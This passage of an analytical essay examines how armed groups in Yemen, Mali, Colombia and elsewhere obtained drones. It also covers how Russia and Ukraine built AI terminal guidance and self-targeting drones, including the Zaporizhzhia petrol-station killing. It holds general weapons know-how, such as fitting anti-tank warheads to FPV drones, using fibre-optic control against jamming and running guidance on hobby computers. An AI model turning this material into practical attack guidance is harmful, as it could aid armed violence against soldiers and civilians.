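On 12 November the Council voted unanimously to renew its sanctions and try to cut off these components (Kossaify, 2026, *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and missile*). It also asked for six experts on the panel instead of four, which may help more than the small increase suggests. The panel wrote its 2025 report without an arms expert because the UN had not yet appointed one, and governments and companies had not answered 63% of its letters by that August.

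The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, is a poor test of what the Houthis can do without their sponsor. They fired missiles and drones at a Saudi airport in July, but they could have drawn on existing stocks, and Iran may not have stopped supplying them. The American representative told the Council that week, citing Yemen's government, that Iran had just flown in equipment and experts (United Nations transcript, *Maintenance of international peace and security*, 2026).

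The removal test therefore has to be a thought experiment. Without Iran, the Houthis would probably have drones more like Islamic State's, which could drop grenades on a trench but not hit Israel. Without the open market, Iran could go back to sending complete weapons, as it did before about 2018. But complete weapons are easier to intercept than motors in a container of cloth, so the arsenal would grow more slowly. The two causes interact, since Iranian designs make the parts dangerous and the parts are cheap enough for the Houthis to build those designs in quantity.

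### What predicts drones across 998 armed groups

The two cases can't show how common either pattern is. In their 2020 article, Chávez and Swed argued that researchers had missed most of the problem by looking only for military drones. Counting only those, they found three armed groups with a drone programme: Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, all sponsored by Iran. When they counted civilian drones as well, the number rose to 40, on every continent except Antarctica. They argue that armed groups need a state's help to get even medium-sized military drones, which are expensive and tightly regulated, but can buy hobby drones with just a credit card.

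In their later study, *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, Chávez and Swed (2024) used data on 998 armed groups from 1995 to 2019 to analyse which characteristics predicted drone adoption. Connections to other armed groups were the strongest predictor, whereas earlier work had given the impression that drones were used by Iranian-sponsored jihadists with territory in the Middle East. Iranian sponsorship was also a statistically significant factor, meaning that the association is unlikely to be due to chance, though it could still be small. Groups that attacked more intensively were also more likely to adopt drones, as were drug traffickers.

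That ranking favours the proliferation explanation, since groups that learn from each other can do without a government. But a government may have taught the first group in the chain. The UN experts on Yemen describe two Houthi engineers who travelled to Somalia to train al-Shabaab, an affiliate of al-Qaeda, in adapting drones and making bombs. If al-Shabaab begins drone attacks, a statistician would reasonably count that as the effect of a network tie, but some of the knowledge would have come from Iran. Islamic State, by contrast, had no sponsor for its drone experiments in the mid-2010s, and *On the Horizon*, an article on drone terrorism, describes how they influenced other groups.

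Any ranking of causes may also rest on few cases. If the number of adopters was close to the 40 groups in the earlier count, only about 4% of the 998 groups had drones by 2019. A link between drones and intense attacks could also run in either direction, because a group with drones can attack more often.

A comparison of terrorist groups and cartels suggests that the two causes have different effects. Iranian-backed groups have progressed furthest, using military-grade drones in precision strikes, according to HSToday's *New Research Compares How Terrorist Groups and Cartels Are Using Drones*. Terrorist groups without a sponsor are more like Mexican cartels in that they use commercial drones and have scattered suppliers. Sponsorship seems to explain which groups get the best drones much better than it explains which groups get drones at all.

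### How armed drones reached states, and a theory of who adopts them

Military drones have spread too, but mainly between governments. Before 2011 only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. According to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann 2020), another 18 countries had obtained them by the end of 2019, and 11 of those had bought from China. The United States exported armed drones to one country in the same period.

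*Who's prone to drone* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) is a statistical study of states from 1994 to 2019. It found no significant difference between democracies and non-democracies in pursuing or obtaining armed drones until 2010. From 2011, non-democracies became more likely to do both. The researchers attribute this to China's arrival as an exporter, which made armed drones easier to get, particularly for non-democracies. Governments that wanted more international status were also more likely to pursue the weapons.

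This is a mixed result for the arms-race explanation. If states armed only because of each other, security threats should explain who bought. Threats do matter, since *Droning On* (2017), an earlier study of drones in general, found that countries with territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek them. But supply and prestige also matter, and neither is a response to a rival's weapons. Still, a Chinese arms sale is not purely a market transaction, because the Chinese government can forbid it. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, studies such exports as "drone diplomacy" within the competition between the United States and China. It also identifies Turkey and Iran as willing sellers of low-cost military drones. Each new owner is also a possible state sponsor of armed groups, although a government that has bought a few expensive aircraft may be reluctant to give them away.

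Michael Horowitz, one of the three researchers, had earlier proposed adoption-capacity theory, a general theory of how military innovations spread. According to this theory, who adopts a new weapon depends on money and organisational change. The financial burden depends on the price of each unit and whether a civilian market has already paid for the underlying technology. The organisational burden depends on how much a group must retrain people, rewrite its plans and take resources from those who did things the old way. Few navies have aircraft carriers because they require a great deal of both money and organisational change. Suicide bombing is cheap but requires a group to reorganise around it, and older groups with settled habits adopted it more slowly than young ones.

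The theory fits the two drone programmes rather well. A hobby drone is cheap and needs little organisation to use. When Libyan rebels bought a small Canadian drone in 2011, they needed barely a day of training, according to someone with a stake in the manufacturer. Islamic State also had to make munitions and train crews, but a group that was running cities could manage that. A long-range drone requires engineers, workshops and people who can plan a strike a thousand kilometres away. Iran's advisers gave the Houthis much of this organisation, which may matter more than the parts.

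Adoption-capacity theory also explains why drone terrorism took so long to arrive. Armed groups had wanted such weapons for decades. Chávez and Swed recount how Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, tried and failed in 1994 to spray the nerve agent sarin from a miniature crop-spraying helicopter. Rezwan Ferdaus, an American who planned to fly explosive-laden model aircraft into the Pentagon and the Capitol, would have needed a long runway and faced problems with weight and stability. Commercial manufacturers later solved these problems for photographers and farmers by building drones that take off vertically, steady themselves and follow a programmed route. The motive came first, and the attacks followed once the product was good enough, as the proliferation explanation predicts. Adoption-capacity theory doesn't explain why the price fell. Consumer demand was the main cause in this case, but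 satellite navigation, which these drones depend on, began as an American military system.

### Hundreds of groups since 2020

The figures since 2020 are much larger than the earlier ones. *What's driving conflict today* (2025), by the conflict monitor ACLED, reports that 469 non-state groups used drones in attacks at least once in the five years to 2025. In 2025 alone, groups did so in at least 17 countries. The total includes militias and gangs as well as insurgents, so a local militia with one quadcopter counts the same as the Houthis. Even so, state sponsors can hardly have supplied hundreds of groups, so many must have got their drones without a sponsor, as the proliferation explanation requires.

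Only 58 of the 469 groups first used drones in attacks in 2025, fewer than one might expect from talk of exponential growth. If about 40 of the other 411 were already using armed drones before 2021, roughly 90 groups a year started between 2021 and 2024. The number of groups starting each year may therefore have peaked, perhaps because most groups that want drones already have them. The number of attacks can still keep growing long after new groups stop adopting drones.

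Myanmar has had one of the world's highest rates of drone use by armed groups since the military coup of February 2021. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid adoption to commercial components, open-source knowledge, informal networks that share what they learn, and improvised production. The state's own military did set off this adoption, but through the coup rather than an arms race with another state.

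In Colombia the rise came later and was very steep. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) gives two sets of figures:

| Drone attacks in Colombia | ACLED | Defence ministry |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 38 | 61 |
| 2025 | 149 | 333 |

One of the two counts for 2025 is more than twice the other, so neither reliably measures the level, but both show the same trend. The attacks also spread from 12 municipalities in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and by then almost all the major armed groups were thought to have armed drones.

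The Colombian case is evidence against the simplest version of the proliferation explanation, in which availability alone leads to attacks. The army had seized nine drones from the FARC, then the country's largest rebel group, as early as 2002, and by 2023 good camera drones had been on general sale for about ten years. If availability were enough, the attacks should have started much sooner. Something else must have changed, most likely knowledge of how to arm a drone, fly it under fire and keep doing so after losses. Such knowledge can spread through videos and forums, which would still be proliferation. It can also come from a war between states, and Russia had been fighting Ukraine for two years when the Colombian figures rose sharply. The timing is consistent with both.

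Training in Ukraine's International Legion cannot have started the rise in drone attacks by Mexican cartels, because the attacks had begun to multiply before Ukraine founded the Legion. They rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. The press reports of cartel-linked men training in the Legion, which Kempkey and colleagues cite, date only from July 2025, when Ukrainian counterintelligence was still investigating the allegation. The cartels already had aircraft and pilots when they began to drop bombs, because traffickers had been using drones to scout routes and carry contraband. This fits the finding that drug-trafficking groups adopt drones more readily. Mali, where Ukrainian trainers played a part, offers better evidence on whether such training makes attacks more skilful.

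### How little AI these drones use

Most of these drones use very little AI. The pilot of a Phantom watches a screen, chooses a target and releases a grenade, while ordinary control software keeps the aircraft steady. A long-range Houthi drone can fly to coordinates entered by a person. Some commercial models use simple machine vision to avoid obstacles or follow a moving object, but the attacks on Mosul did not depend on it.

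The Houthi arsenal is good evidence that rivalry between states can create an asymmetric threat, but that rivalry was between Iran and its enemies, and Iran passed on missiles, designs and training. An AI arms race can't have caused a threat that contains hardly any AI. Even if every government had agreed in 2015 to build no military AI, and kept its word, Islamic State would still have had its Phantom drones over Mosul.

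These cases also don't support the claim that the spread of AI drives the new threats. The technology that spread was cameras, motors, batteries and navigation chips, so the 469 groups are not evidence about AI for either explanation.

Drones are still a useful precedent for how a civilian technology reaches armed groups, but AI software could spread faster than drones did once somebody has released it. A customs officer can find an engine among rolls of cloth, but no border check will find a downloaded model. A published model also costs nothing to copy, whereas the Houthis have to pay for every motor.

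Drones are also starting to use AI to find their own targets. AI could replace the skilled pilot and the radio link, which defenders can jam. It would reach armed groups that already have aircraft, explosives and workshops, and controls on AI alone would not take these away.

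## Mali: Ukrainian trainers and shop-bought drones

In Mali, two allied armed groups fight the same enemies with similar drones, but only one says Ukrainians trained it. Comparing them gives some idea of what foreign training adds to drones that anybody can buy.

The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA, after its French name) is a coalition of mostly Tuareg separatists who want independence for northern Mali. It has used that name only since November 2024, and its predecessors carried out the earlier attacks. Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM) is al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region and wants Islamic law. Both are at war with Mali's military government, which Russia has backed since 2021, first through the Wagner mercenary group and later through the Africa Corps, a force under the Russian defence ministry.

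### The war and the offensive of April 2026

The army and Wagner took the northern town of Kidal from the separatists in November 2023. Eight months later, at Tinzaouaten on the Algerian border, the separatists and JNIM fighters inflicted one of Wagner's worst defeats in Africa. GZERO Media's *Has the war in Ukraine spilled over into Mali?* puts the reported dead at 84 Wagner men and 47 Malian soldiers, though the *New York Times* could later confirm only 46 and 24. A spokesman for Ukrainian military intelligence, Andriy Yusov, said the rebels had received the "necessary information" for the attack. Mali then broke off relations with Ukraine.

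JNIM and the separatists had fought each other on and off until April 2024. In an interview with CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, the French journalist Wassim Nasr says they reached a formal deal around February 2025. The FLA accepted Islamic law, and the two sides agreed to an "exchange of assets and of capabilities". The FLA had no bomb makers, for example, so it got bombs from JNIM.

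On 25 April 2026 the allies attacked cities across Mali at once. A suicide car bomber killed the defence minister, and the two groups retook Kidal. According to Nasr, the Africa Corps did not have enough helicopters and drones to defend every base, so it concentrated on the capital, Bamako, and negotiated its withdrawal from Kidal.

### Who attacked first and who attacks most

JNIM was the first of the two to use an armed drone. In September 2023 one of its quadcopters dropped two improvised bombs on a rival militia in central Mali, but neither went off. The account comes from ACLED, whose data Reuters published on 25 November 2026 in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*, an investigation by Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026).

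The separatists were also learning to fly drones. Their spokesman, Mohamed Elmaouloud Ramadane, told Reuters that Ukrainians trained them in 2023 on a 30-day course outside Mali. They first used kamikaze drones, which fly into the target and explode, about ten months later at Tinzaouaten, so the course took place in roughly the same month as JNIM's first attack.

The later steps in the table below come mostly from Lyammouri and Milnes (2026), *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*. First-person-view (FPV) drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera.

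| | JNIM | FLA and its predecessors |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | First bombs dropped from a drone | 30-day Ukrainian course (approximate date) |
| July 2024 | | First kamikaze attacks |
| February 2025 | FPV drones with bombs in plastic bottles | Chinese surveillance drone converted to carry weapons |
| April 2025 | First kamikaze attack, in Togo | |
| June 2025 | Drones and ground troops together, across a border | FPV drone with an anti-tank warhead |
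| July 2025 | | Drones steered through a fibre-optic cable |
| March 2026 | | About 25 drones in one attack |

JNIM's kamikaze attacks thus began in 2025, but analysts told Reuters that the group stepped them up in 2026. Lyammouri and Milnes, whose data end in early July 2026, found JNIM relying increasingly on dropping bombs instead. Both can be right if the increase in kamikaze attacks came in the second half of the year. A drone that drops its bomb can be reused, which suits a group that attacks often and has few drones to spare.

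ACLED counts 235 drone attacks by JNIM, the FLA and the FLA's predecessors from 2023 to mid-November 2026. JNIM, which has no known state trainer, carried out 187 of them, or about four in five, and it started first. The proliferation explanation therefore passes a hoop test, which required that an armed group be able to begin and sustain a drone campaign without a state sponsor.

But the figures are weak evidence of how much the Ukrainian training helped. JNIM began its attacks ten months earlier. Counting from each group's first attack, JNIM has averaged about 4.9 attacks a month and the FLA about 1.7, so the ratio between them falls from nearly four to just under three. JNIM also fights in several countries, while the FLA fights in northern Mali. If JNIM has three times as many fighters as the FLA, the two groups have carried out about the same number of attacks per fighter each month.

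The trend is uncertain too. ACLED's published totals for JNIM rose from at least 69, in Channel Africa's *Jihadist groups expand drone warfare across West Africa*, to more than 100 in March 2026, in The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026), and then to 187. Some of this rise may come from differences in what ACLED was counting, because the first figure covers strikes in two countries and the second covers "cases of drone violence".

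Dutch Caribbean News' *Are 'low-cost, high-impact' drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* cites an ACLED count of 28 FLA attacks in 2024 and 2025. If ACLED has not revised that count, the FLA carried out about 20 more in the first ten and a half months of 2026. Its monthly rate has barely changed, so whatever the Ukrainians have done for the group, they have not made it attack much more often.

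### Fewer attacks, better pilots

Lyammouri and Milnes analysed 245 drone incidents in seven countries and rank the FLA among the most advanced non-state drone users in the world. They find that JNIM has shown no new capability in over a year.

In June 2025 the FLA hit an Africa Corps convoy with an FPV drone carrying the warhead of a rocket-propelled grenade. Such a warhead can pierce armour that JNIM's improvised bombs cannot. The drone costs a few hundred dollars, and the warhead is easy to find in the region. A month later the FLA had drones that unroll a thin fibre-optic cable as they fly. These drones send no radio signal, so defenders cannot jam them.

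The most elaborate attack came on 11 March 2026, when 18 pilots flew about 25 drones in two waves at an army camp beside Gao airport. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that this took about 8,600 hours of training, or nearly 480 for each pilot. A 30-day course would provide only 300 hours even at ten hours a day, so the FLA must have practised a great deal on its own or had trainers for much longer than a month. (The estimate adapts Ukrainian training figures to conditions in the Sahel, so it can't show who did the training.)

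More skilled attacks do not necessarily do more harm, though. A Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12 of the drones at Gao, and satellite images from the next day showed no major damage. JNIM's much simpler kamikaze attack in Togo in April 2025 killed five soldiers. The FLA's pilots can also make mistakes, and Nasr mentions that the son of one of its leaders died in February while handling an explosive FPV drone.

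Kempkey and colleagues expected practical knowledge from war zones to raise the success rate of attacks more than the number of attempts. The FLA's record fits the prediction about attempts well, but it fits the one about success rate only if precision counts as success, because nobody has published a comparison of how many of each group's attacks achieved their aim.

### What Ukraine provided

By September 2026 the Ukrainian role had gone beyond a training course. CNN's *Ukraine is fighting Russia anywhere it can* (2026) reported that about 15 Ukrainian specialists were in northern Mali with the FLA. One operator described watching a rebel drone's video feed over the internet and telling the crew by radio where to fly. His superiors had forbidden him to go to the front.

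A Ukrainian intelligence source told CNN that the deployment's purpose was to put pressure on Russia and make it look like an unreliable ally. The source said Ukraine now uses its drone expertise as a diplomatic tool. The deployment also lets Ukraine test equipment in a desert. For the motive test, this is about as strong as evidence of covert sponsorship usually gets, because someone inside the sponsoring government named the rival as the reason.

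Ukraine officially denies supporting illegal armed groups. Its foreign ministry repeated the denial on 2 November, called the accusations by Mali and Niger unfounded, and said that neither country had produced credible evidence since breaking off relations, according to the Bosnian broadcaster Federalna's *Ukrajina odbacila optužbe Malija i Nigera o podršci naoružanim grupama* (2026). The FLA denies that Ukrainians took a direct part in its operations. That denial is hard to reconcile with an operator guiding its drones during a mission, unless "direct" means being at the front.

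The training is fairly well established, since the FLA's spokesman confirmed it on the record and Ukrainians separately confirmed it to CNN. The extent of the help is less certain, because an intelligence service may want to exaggerate its reach. CNN's source also said that troops from Chad, Niger and Burkina Faso had gone to Mali for Ukrainian training, which is odd because the governments of Niger and Burkina Faso accuse Ukraine of sponsoring terrorism.

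Less is known about where the drones came from than about where the skills came from. Corey-Boulet and colleagues could not find out where either group got its aircraft. Experts told them that the groups bought commercial models, had them smuggled into the desert and refitted them for war. The known models are consistent with this account. The converted surveillance drone was a Chinese FlyDragon, and JNIM flies the DJI Mavic, which costs $500 to $700.

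In October 2024, *Le Monde* alleged that Ukraine was also giving the separatists drones, help it called "discreet but decisive". Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Targets Russian Forces in Sahel* reports that Ukraine rejected the story as a Russian narrative. A month before the *Le Monde* story, Ramadane had said that the group acquired its own drones and had received none from Ukraine (Milnes and Lyammouri, 2025, *Countering JNIM's Drone Proliferation in the Sahel*). Neither Ukraine nor the group is a neutral source. If *Le Monde* was right, a state supplied the FLA with drones as well as training, and only JNIM is a clear example of a group that buys its own.

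Even JNIM does not get everything from shops. Nasr says the groups took most of their other weapons from army barracks and got some on the black market.

### Whether the skills reached JNIM

The Ukrainian course can't have contributed to JNIM's first attack. The two took place around the same time, and Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that JNIM had already been preparing for about three months. JNIM and the separatists were also still enemies.

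By June 2025 Milnes and Lyammouri had confirmed over two dozen JNIM drone incidents, 82% of them since March, just after the deal to exchange capabilities. The first kamikaze attack followed in April. A separatist commander, Colonel Hussein Ghulam, had moved to JNIM in mid-2024, and reports connect him with its drone operations, though nobody has verified his role. Pawel Wójcik, who follows jihadist groups, goes further. The summary of his *Ukraine's Intervention in the Sahel is Hurting Russia* (2026) states that Ukrainian drone tactics "are already reaching the jihadists".

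The timing suggests that the deal may have helped JNIM, but the group was flying armed FPV drones in Burkina Faso by February 2025, which leaves very little time for the deal to have been the reason. If the FLA had shared everything it knew, JNIM should also have moved on to fibre-optic drones and large coordinated attacks, but it did not. Perhaps the FLA passed on only the basics, or perhaps JNIM saw no reason to spend scarce drones on difficult attacks. Reuters could not determine whether JNIM had benefited from the Ukrainian training.

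Suppose that without Ukraine the FLA and its predecessors would have carried out no drone attacks, an assumption that surely overstates the effect of the arms race. The total would have fallen from 235 to 187, or by 20%. Ukrainian help would have been necessary for more than half of the attacks only if at least 70 of JNIM's had also depended on it. Without commercial drones, nearly all the attacks by both groups would probably not have happened, unless a state had supplied aircraft. This rough calculation counts every attack equally, so it understates any effect the training had on the quality of the attacks.

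### Does the skill need a state?

This suggests that armed groups got their hardware from the market and much of their skill from the rivalry between Russia and Ukraine. Karen Allen of the Institute for Security Studies comes close to this view in allAfrica's *Is Africa Becoming a New Arena for Adaptive Drone Warfare?* (2026), which describes armed groups acquiring Ukrainian know-how for using commercial drones. If so, the two causes interact, since the hardware and the skill each make the other more valuable.

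In allAfrica's *Who Wins From Ukraine's Drones in Mali?* (2026), Sergey Eledinov objects that fifteen specialists cannot raise the general level of the fighters or change the character of the war. One of the Ukrainians told CNN that they had helped take Kidal, but the FLA's footage from there shows only four drone strikes in an offensive involving thousands of men. Eledinov also points to an ambush near Niono on 28 September, which nothing connects with the FLA. JNIM drones struck an Africa Corps convoy first, and at least four Russians died.

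This objection weakens the claim that Ukraine decided the battle for Kidal more than it weakens the claim about skill. Trainers can teach people who then teach others, and an operator working over the internet can assist several crews in a day. Drone attacks had also weakened government positions around Kidal in the weeks before the town fell.

A more serious difficulty is that armed groups may not need a state to teach them the skill either. Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to share drone skills with its African branches, according to UN experts whom Corey-Boulet and colleagues cite. That is almost as many people as Ukraine had in Mali. Islamic State's Sahel branch made its drone debut in January 2026 with a combined drone and ground assault on the main air base in Niger's capital, a far more ambitious start than JNIM's. Serwat, an analyst at ACLED, notes that some attackers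 in a video of the assault spoke Kanuri, a language of the Lake Chad basin, so the Nigerian branch may have lent its more experienced drone operators.

Groups can also learn without meeting a trainer, for example by studying the war in Ukraine on YouTube and Instagram. The terrorism researcher Don Rassler calls African extremists' drone innovations "mostly homegrown" in *Drone Terror Rising* (2026), published by ADF, a magazine of the US military's Africa Command. Milnes and Lyammouri think JNIM may be using open-weight AI models to get around software limits on where commercial drones can fly. They infer this from what the group has managed to do and have no direct evidence that it used a model.

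The evidence so far supports part of the objection. Groups can learn to drop bombs and fly kamikaze drones without a state's help, as JNIM did. But the FLA is still better than every other group in the region at the most demanding attacks. Islamic State's trainers have not produced anything comparable, and its Nigerian branch had carried out only 15 drone attacks since 2024 by ACLED's latest count. Ukrainian training is a plausible reason for the FLA's lead, but Ukraine may also have chosen a group that was already capable. Outside the region, the Myanmar opposition has launched coordinated attacks on the scale of the one at Gao, apparently with commercial parts and shared know-how, so a state trainer may help groups learn faster without being essential.

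The extremists Rassler describes learn from free videos of a war between two states. This supports the arms-race explanation only weakly, because the internet spread the knowledge to people neither government meant to help. The rivalry is also part of an ordinary war, not an AI arms race. The FLA's pilots can lock a drone on to a moving vehicle, which suggests some tracking software, but most of what the Ukrainians taught appears to be human skill.

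Extra drones might now help these groups more than extra trainers would. Lyammouri and Milnes judge that a shortage of drones, not of skill, limits them. The groups have tried nearly every advanced tactic but use none on a large scale. Ukraine made an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024, and the researchers think a group would need its own industry or a state sponsor to approach that number. Drones bought on the open market have been enough for 235 attacks in three years, but smuggling small consignments across the Sahara may not supply enough for a campaign like Ukraine's.

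Russia could inadvertently make up some of the shortage. After losing Kidal, the Africa Corps began flying FPV attack drones of its own, according to ADF's *Africa Corps Adds Drones in Mali* (2026). Kyiv Post's *Russian Shahed Drone Downed in Mali, Marking First Potential Use in Africa* cites a Ukrainian official as saying that rebels shot down a Russian Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design, in May. The rebels already arm themselves from captured barracks, so they will presumably take the drones too.

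## Drones that find their own targets, from Ukraine outward

In 2020 armed groups in Libya used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone whose maker, STM, advertises face recognition and an "autonomous hit" capability. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell cites a United Nations finding that non-state actors received Kargus despite an arms embargo. The UN's experts did not establish that any drone hunted people on its own, though the episode is often described as the first time one did. A drone that can choose a target may also fly under a pilot's control. Proof that a group used the drones does not show which mode it chose or whether anyone died.

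The Libyan case is better evidence about how groups obtain these weapons. The groups got a finished drone from an arms manufacturer and did not have to build one from civilian parts. This route fits the arms-race explanation, although the episode does not show that STM developed the drone because of a rival state.

The war between Russia and Ukraine offers far more evidence. It is also the closest of these cases to a strict AI arms race, because the two states have been developing military AI in direct response to each other.

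### How jamming put image recognition on board

The pilot of an FPV drone usually steers by radio. Hills and buildings can block the signal, and jammers can drown it out by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies. Russian forces place portable jammers around valuable equipment, each covering a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so the drone loses contact during its final approach, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

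With terminal guidance, a small computer on the drone flies the last part of the route. The pilot finds a target on the screen and flips a switch. One program then follows the target from frame to frame while another steers towards it, so the attack continues if the signal disappears. TFL-1, a Ukrainian module made by the company The Fourth Law, takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine, and that distance is longer than the range of the portable jammers.

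Russia introduced image recognition on its Lancet-3 attack drones in the second half of 2023. Ukraine announced in February 2024 that it would soon have an equivalent and demonstrated such drones in March, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). The early versions worked badly. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locks on to an armoured vehicle and then swerves into a pile of debris. Both armies turned to fibre-optic drones, which resist jamming without any AI.

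AI guidance became common on Ukrainian drones in 2025. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, only about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. In September 2025, the manufacturer Vyriy announced mass production of an FPV drone with TFL-1 AI guidance as standard (Litnarovych, *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They're Already Winning*). The Pentagon is paying for 33,000 AI strike kits for Ukraine (Euromaidan Press, *FT*). By the spring of 2026, Ukraine was using AI guidance on longer-range drones to attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front (Axe, 2026, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*).

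Russia, meanwhile, was putting basic terminal guidance on every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a small plane made of foam and plywood. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) cites about 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancet launches. The first Molniyas cost around $300 each, while a Lancet costs about $50,000.

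### How much the guidance helps

Ukrainian operators told CSIS that FPV missions usually succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%. The study puts the rate with onboard guidance at 70 to 80%. It describes this as three to four times better, but against its own starting range of 10 to 20% the improvement would be 3.5 to 8 times. Highly skilled pilots would gain much less than poor ones, since their success rate would be only 1.4 to 2.7 times higher.

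The module also makes each hit cheaper. An ordinary FPV drone costs around $400, according to Defence Blog's *What Ukraine’s drones really cost*, and the module adds $50 to $100. If 15% of ordinary drones hit their targets, each hit costs about $2,700 in drones. If 75% of drones with a $100 module hit, each hit costs about $670.

Those savings depend on hit rates reported by soldiers and manufacturers, who count a hit as landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The Fourth Law claims only a two- to fourfold improvement. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that TFL-1 hit with all of its first ten trial launches, but a drone with a 75% hit rate would do the same in about one of every 18 such trials. In May 2025 another Ukrainian manufacturer told journalists that the technology was still "raw" and had trouble with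 moving targets. The technology has improved since, and about 20 brigades have adopted TFL-1, so it probably helps a great deal, though exactly how much is uncertain.

### Drones that choose for themselves

With terminal guidance, a person still picks the target. Russia has gone further with the V2U, a winged drone that carries up to 3 kilograms of explosive and uses its camera to search for and select targets. Ukrainian specialists found mobile-network modems in the V2Us they recovered in June and July 2025. Those from October and November had no communications equipment, so nobody could have steered them.

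Whether the V2U is fully autonomous depends on the definition. The Pentagon's definition requires that a weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and the V2U seems to meet it. But Bondar and Matt Mande write in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy, in which a machine receives a goal and works out how to achieve it, and that Russia has come closest. Later in the paper, but without that qualification, they say Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

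On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone that chose its own target killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, according to Ukrainian officials. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) describes their evidence. The drones had no antennas and carried small computers made by the American company Nvidia. On the one from the fatal attack, which crashed into a wall on the way, investigators found terrain images for navigation and code showing which objects it had been trained to attack, such as propane tanks. People had programmed it to fly to that petrol station, so it chose only what to hit there.

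The investigators belong to one side in the war, and the wreckage they showed reporters came from two drones other than the one that killed the civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the article does not show that drone's wreckage. Nvidia did confirm that the computers in the photographs were its own.

Ukraine may have killed people this way earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes a test near Bakhmut, about two years before, in which ten quadcopters were sent to destroy everything they encountered and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it, according to a second article in the journal (2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has acknowledged separate tests of self-targeting systems in Crimea.

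### What the weapons are made of

Most of the electronics are civilian. Bondar examined 705 parts relevant to AI that Ukraine recovered from Russian drones. US-based companies made about 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory units, while Chinese companies made less than 9% of the parts overall. These figures identify the manufacturer, which may not be the seller. Nvidia, for example, does not sell its small computers in Russia, but resellers do, for a few hundred dollars. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia's autonomous systems can also run on a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer popular with hobbyists, or on a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones as recently as 2 December.

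Much of the software is public too. The V2U reportedly uses a published image-recognition network. The Ukrainian company ZIR builds on a free autopilot program and trained its own recognition software on open-source data.

Governments added money and combat data. Volunteers designed the Molniya in garages, and the Russian state then paid to mass-produce it. Ukraine's defence ministry built a large library of labelled combat footage, which approved companies can use to train their software. The fighting also lets developers test constantly. Kryzhanivska cites the analyst Ivan Luzghin, who thinks Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours partly to calibrate their guidance. He also thinks Russia studied residents' online videos to see what the drones had hit.

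| What the weapon needs | Where Russia and Ukraine get it | Could an armed group get it without a state? |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, camera and small computer | Commercial suppliers and resellers | Yes |
| General recognition and autopilot software | The internet | Yes |
| A finished guidance module | Their own defence companies | Perhaps, by theft or capture |
| Images of military targets | Combat footage and social media | In part |
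| Repeated tests against jamming and decoys | The front | With difficulty |
| Thousands of identical drones | Government contracts | With difficulty |

Buying the parts is easier than making them work together. ZIR's module is about the size of a bar of soap, but fitting it to a new type of drone can take several weeks to a month. New decoys and camouflage then force developers to retrain the software.

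Capturing a finished module may not help much either, because Ukrainian companies encrypt their software and one widely used system needs a PIN code before each mission. But the Russian computer from Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted, so investigators could read it. Some of the other Russian test drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact, so an armed group that recovered one might be able to copy its contents.

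### Whether armed groups have followed

None of the armed groups in the earlier cases appears to have used a drone that selects its own targets. The FLA in Mali comes closest. Its pilots can lock a drone on to a moving vehicle, but they choose the vehicle themselves. This fits Kempkey and colleagues' view that only human skill has so far spread from war zones.

A small attack of this kind could easily go unrecognized, because the damage looks the same as that from a piloted drone. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia had to take wreckage apart to find the difference, and few armies fighting insurgents have specialists who could do the same. People also mistake piloted drones for autonomous ones. In May 2026 a Russian blogger claimed that Ukrainian drones were homing in on people's faces. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Claims Ukraine Is Using AI Drones That Lock Onto Faces*, a Ukrainian channel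 that studied footage of the alleged strike thought it might show a drone with a directional explosive charge.

The lack of a clear case is therefore weak evidence that no group has such a drone. It is better evidence that no group uses them in large numbers, because repeated waves of drones that send no radio signals would attract attention.

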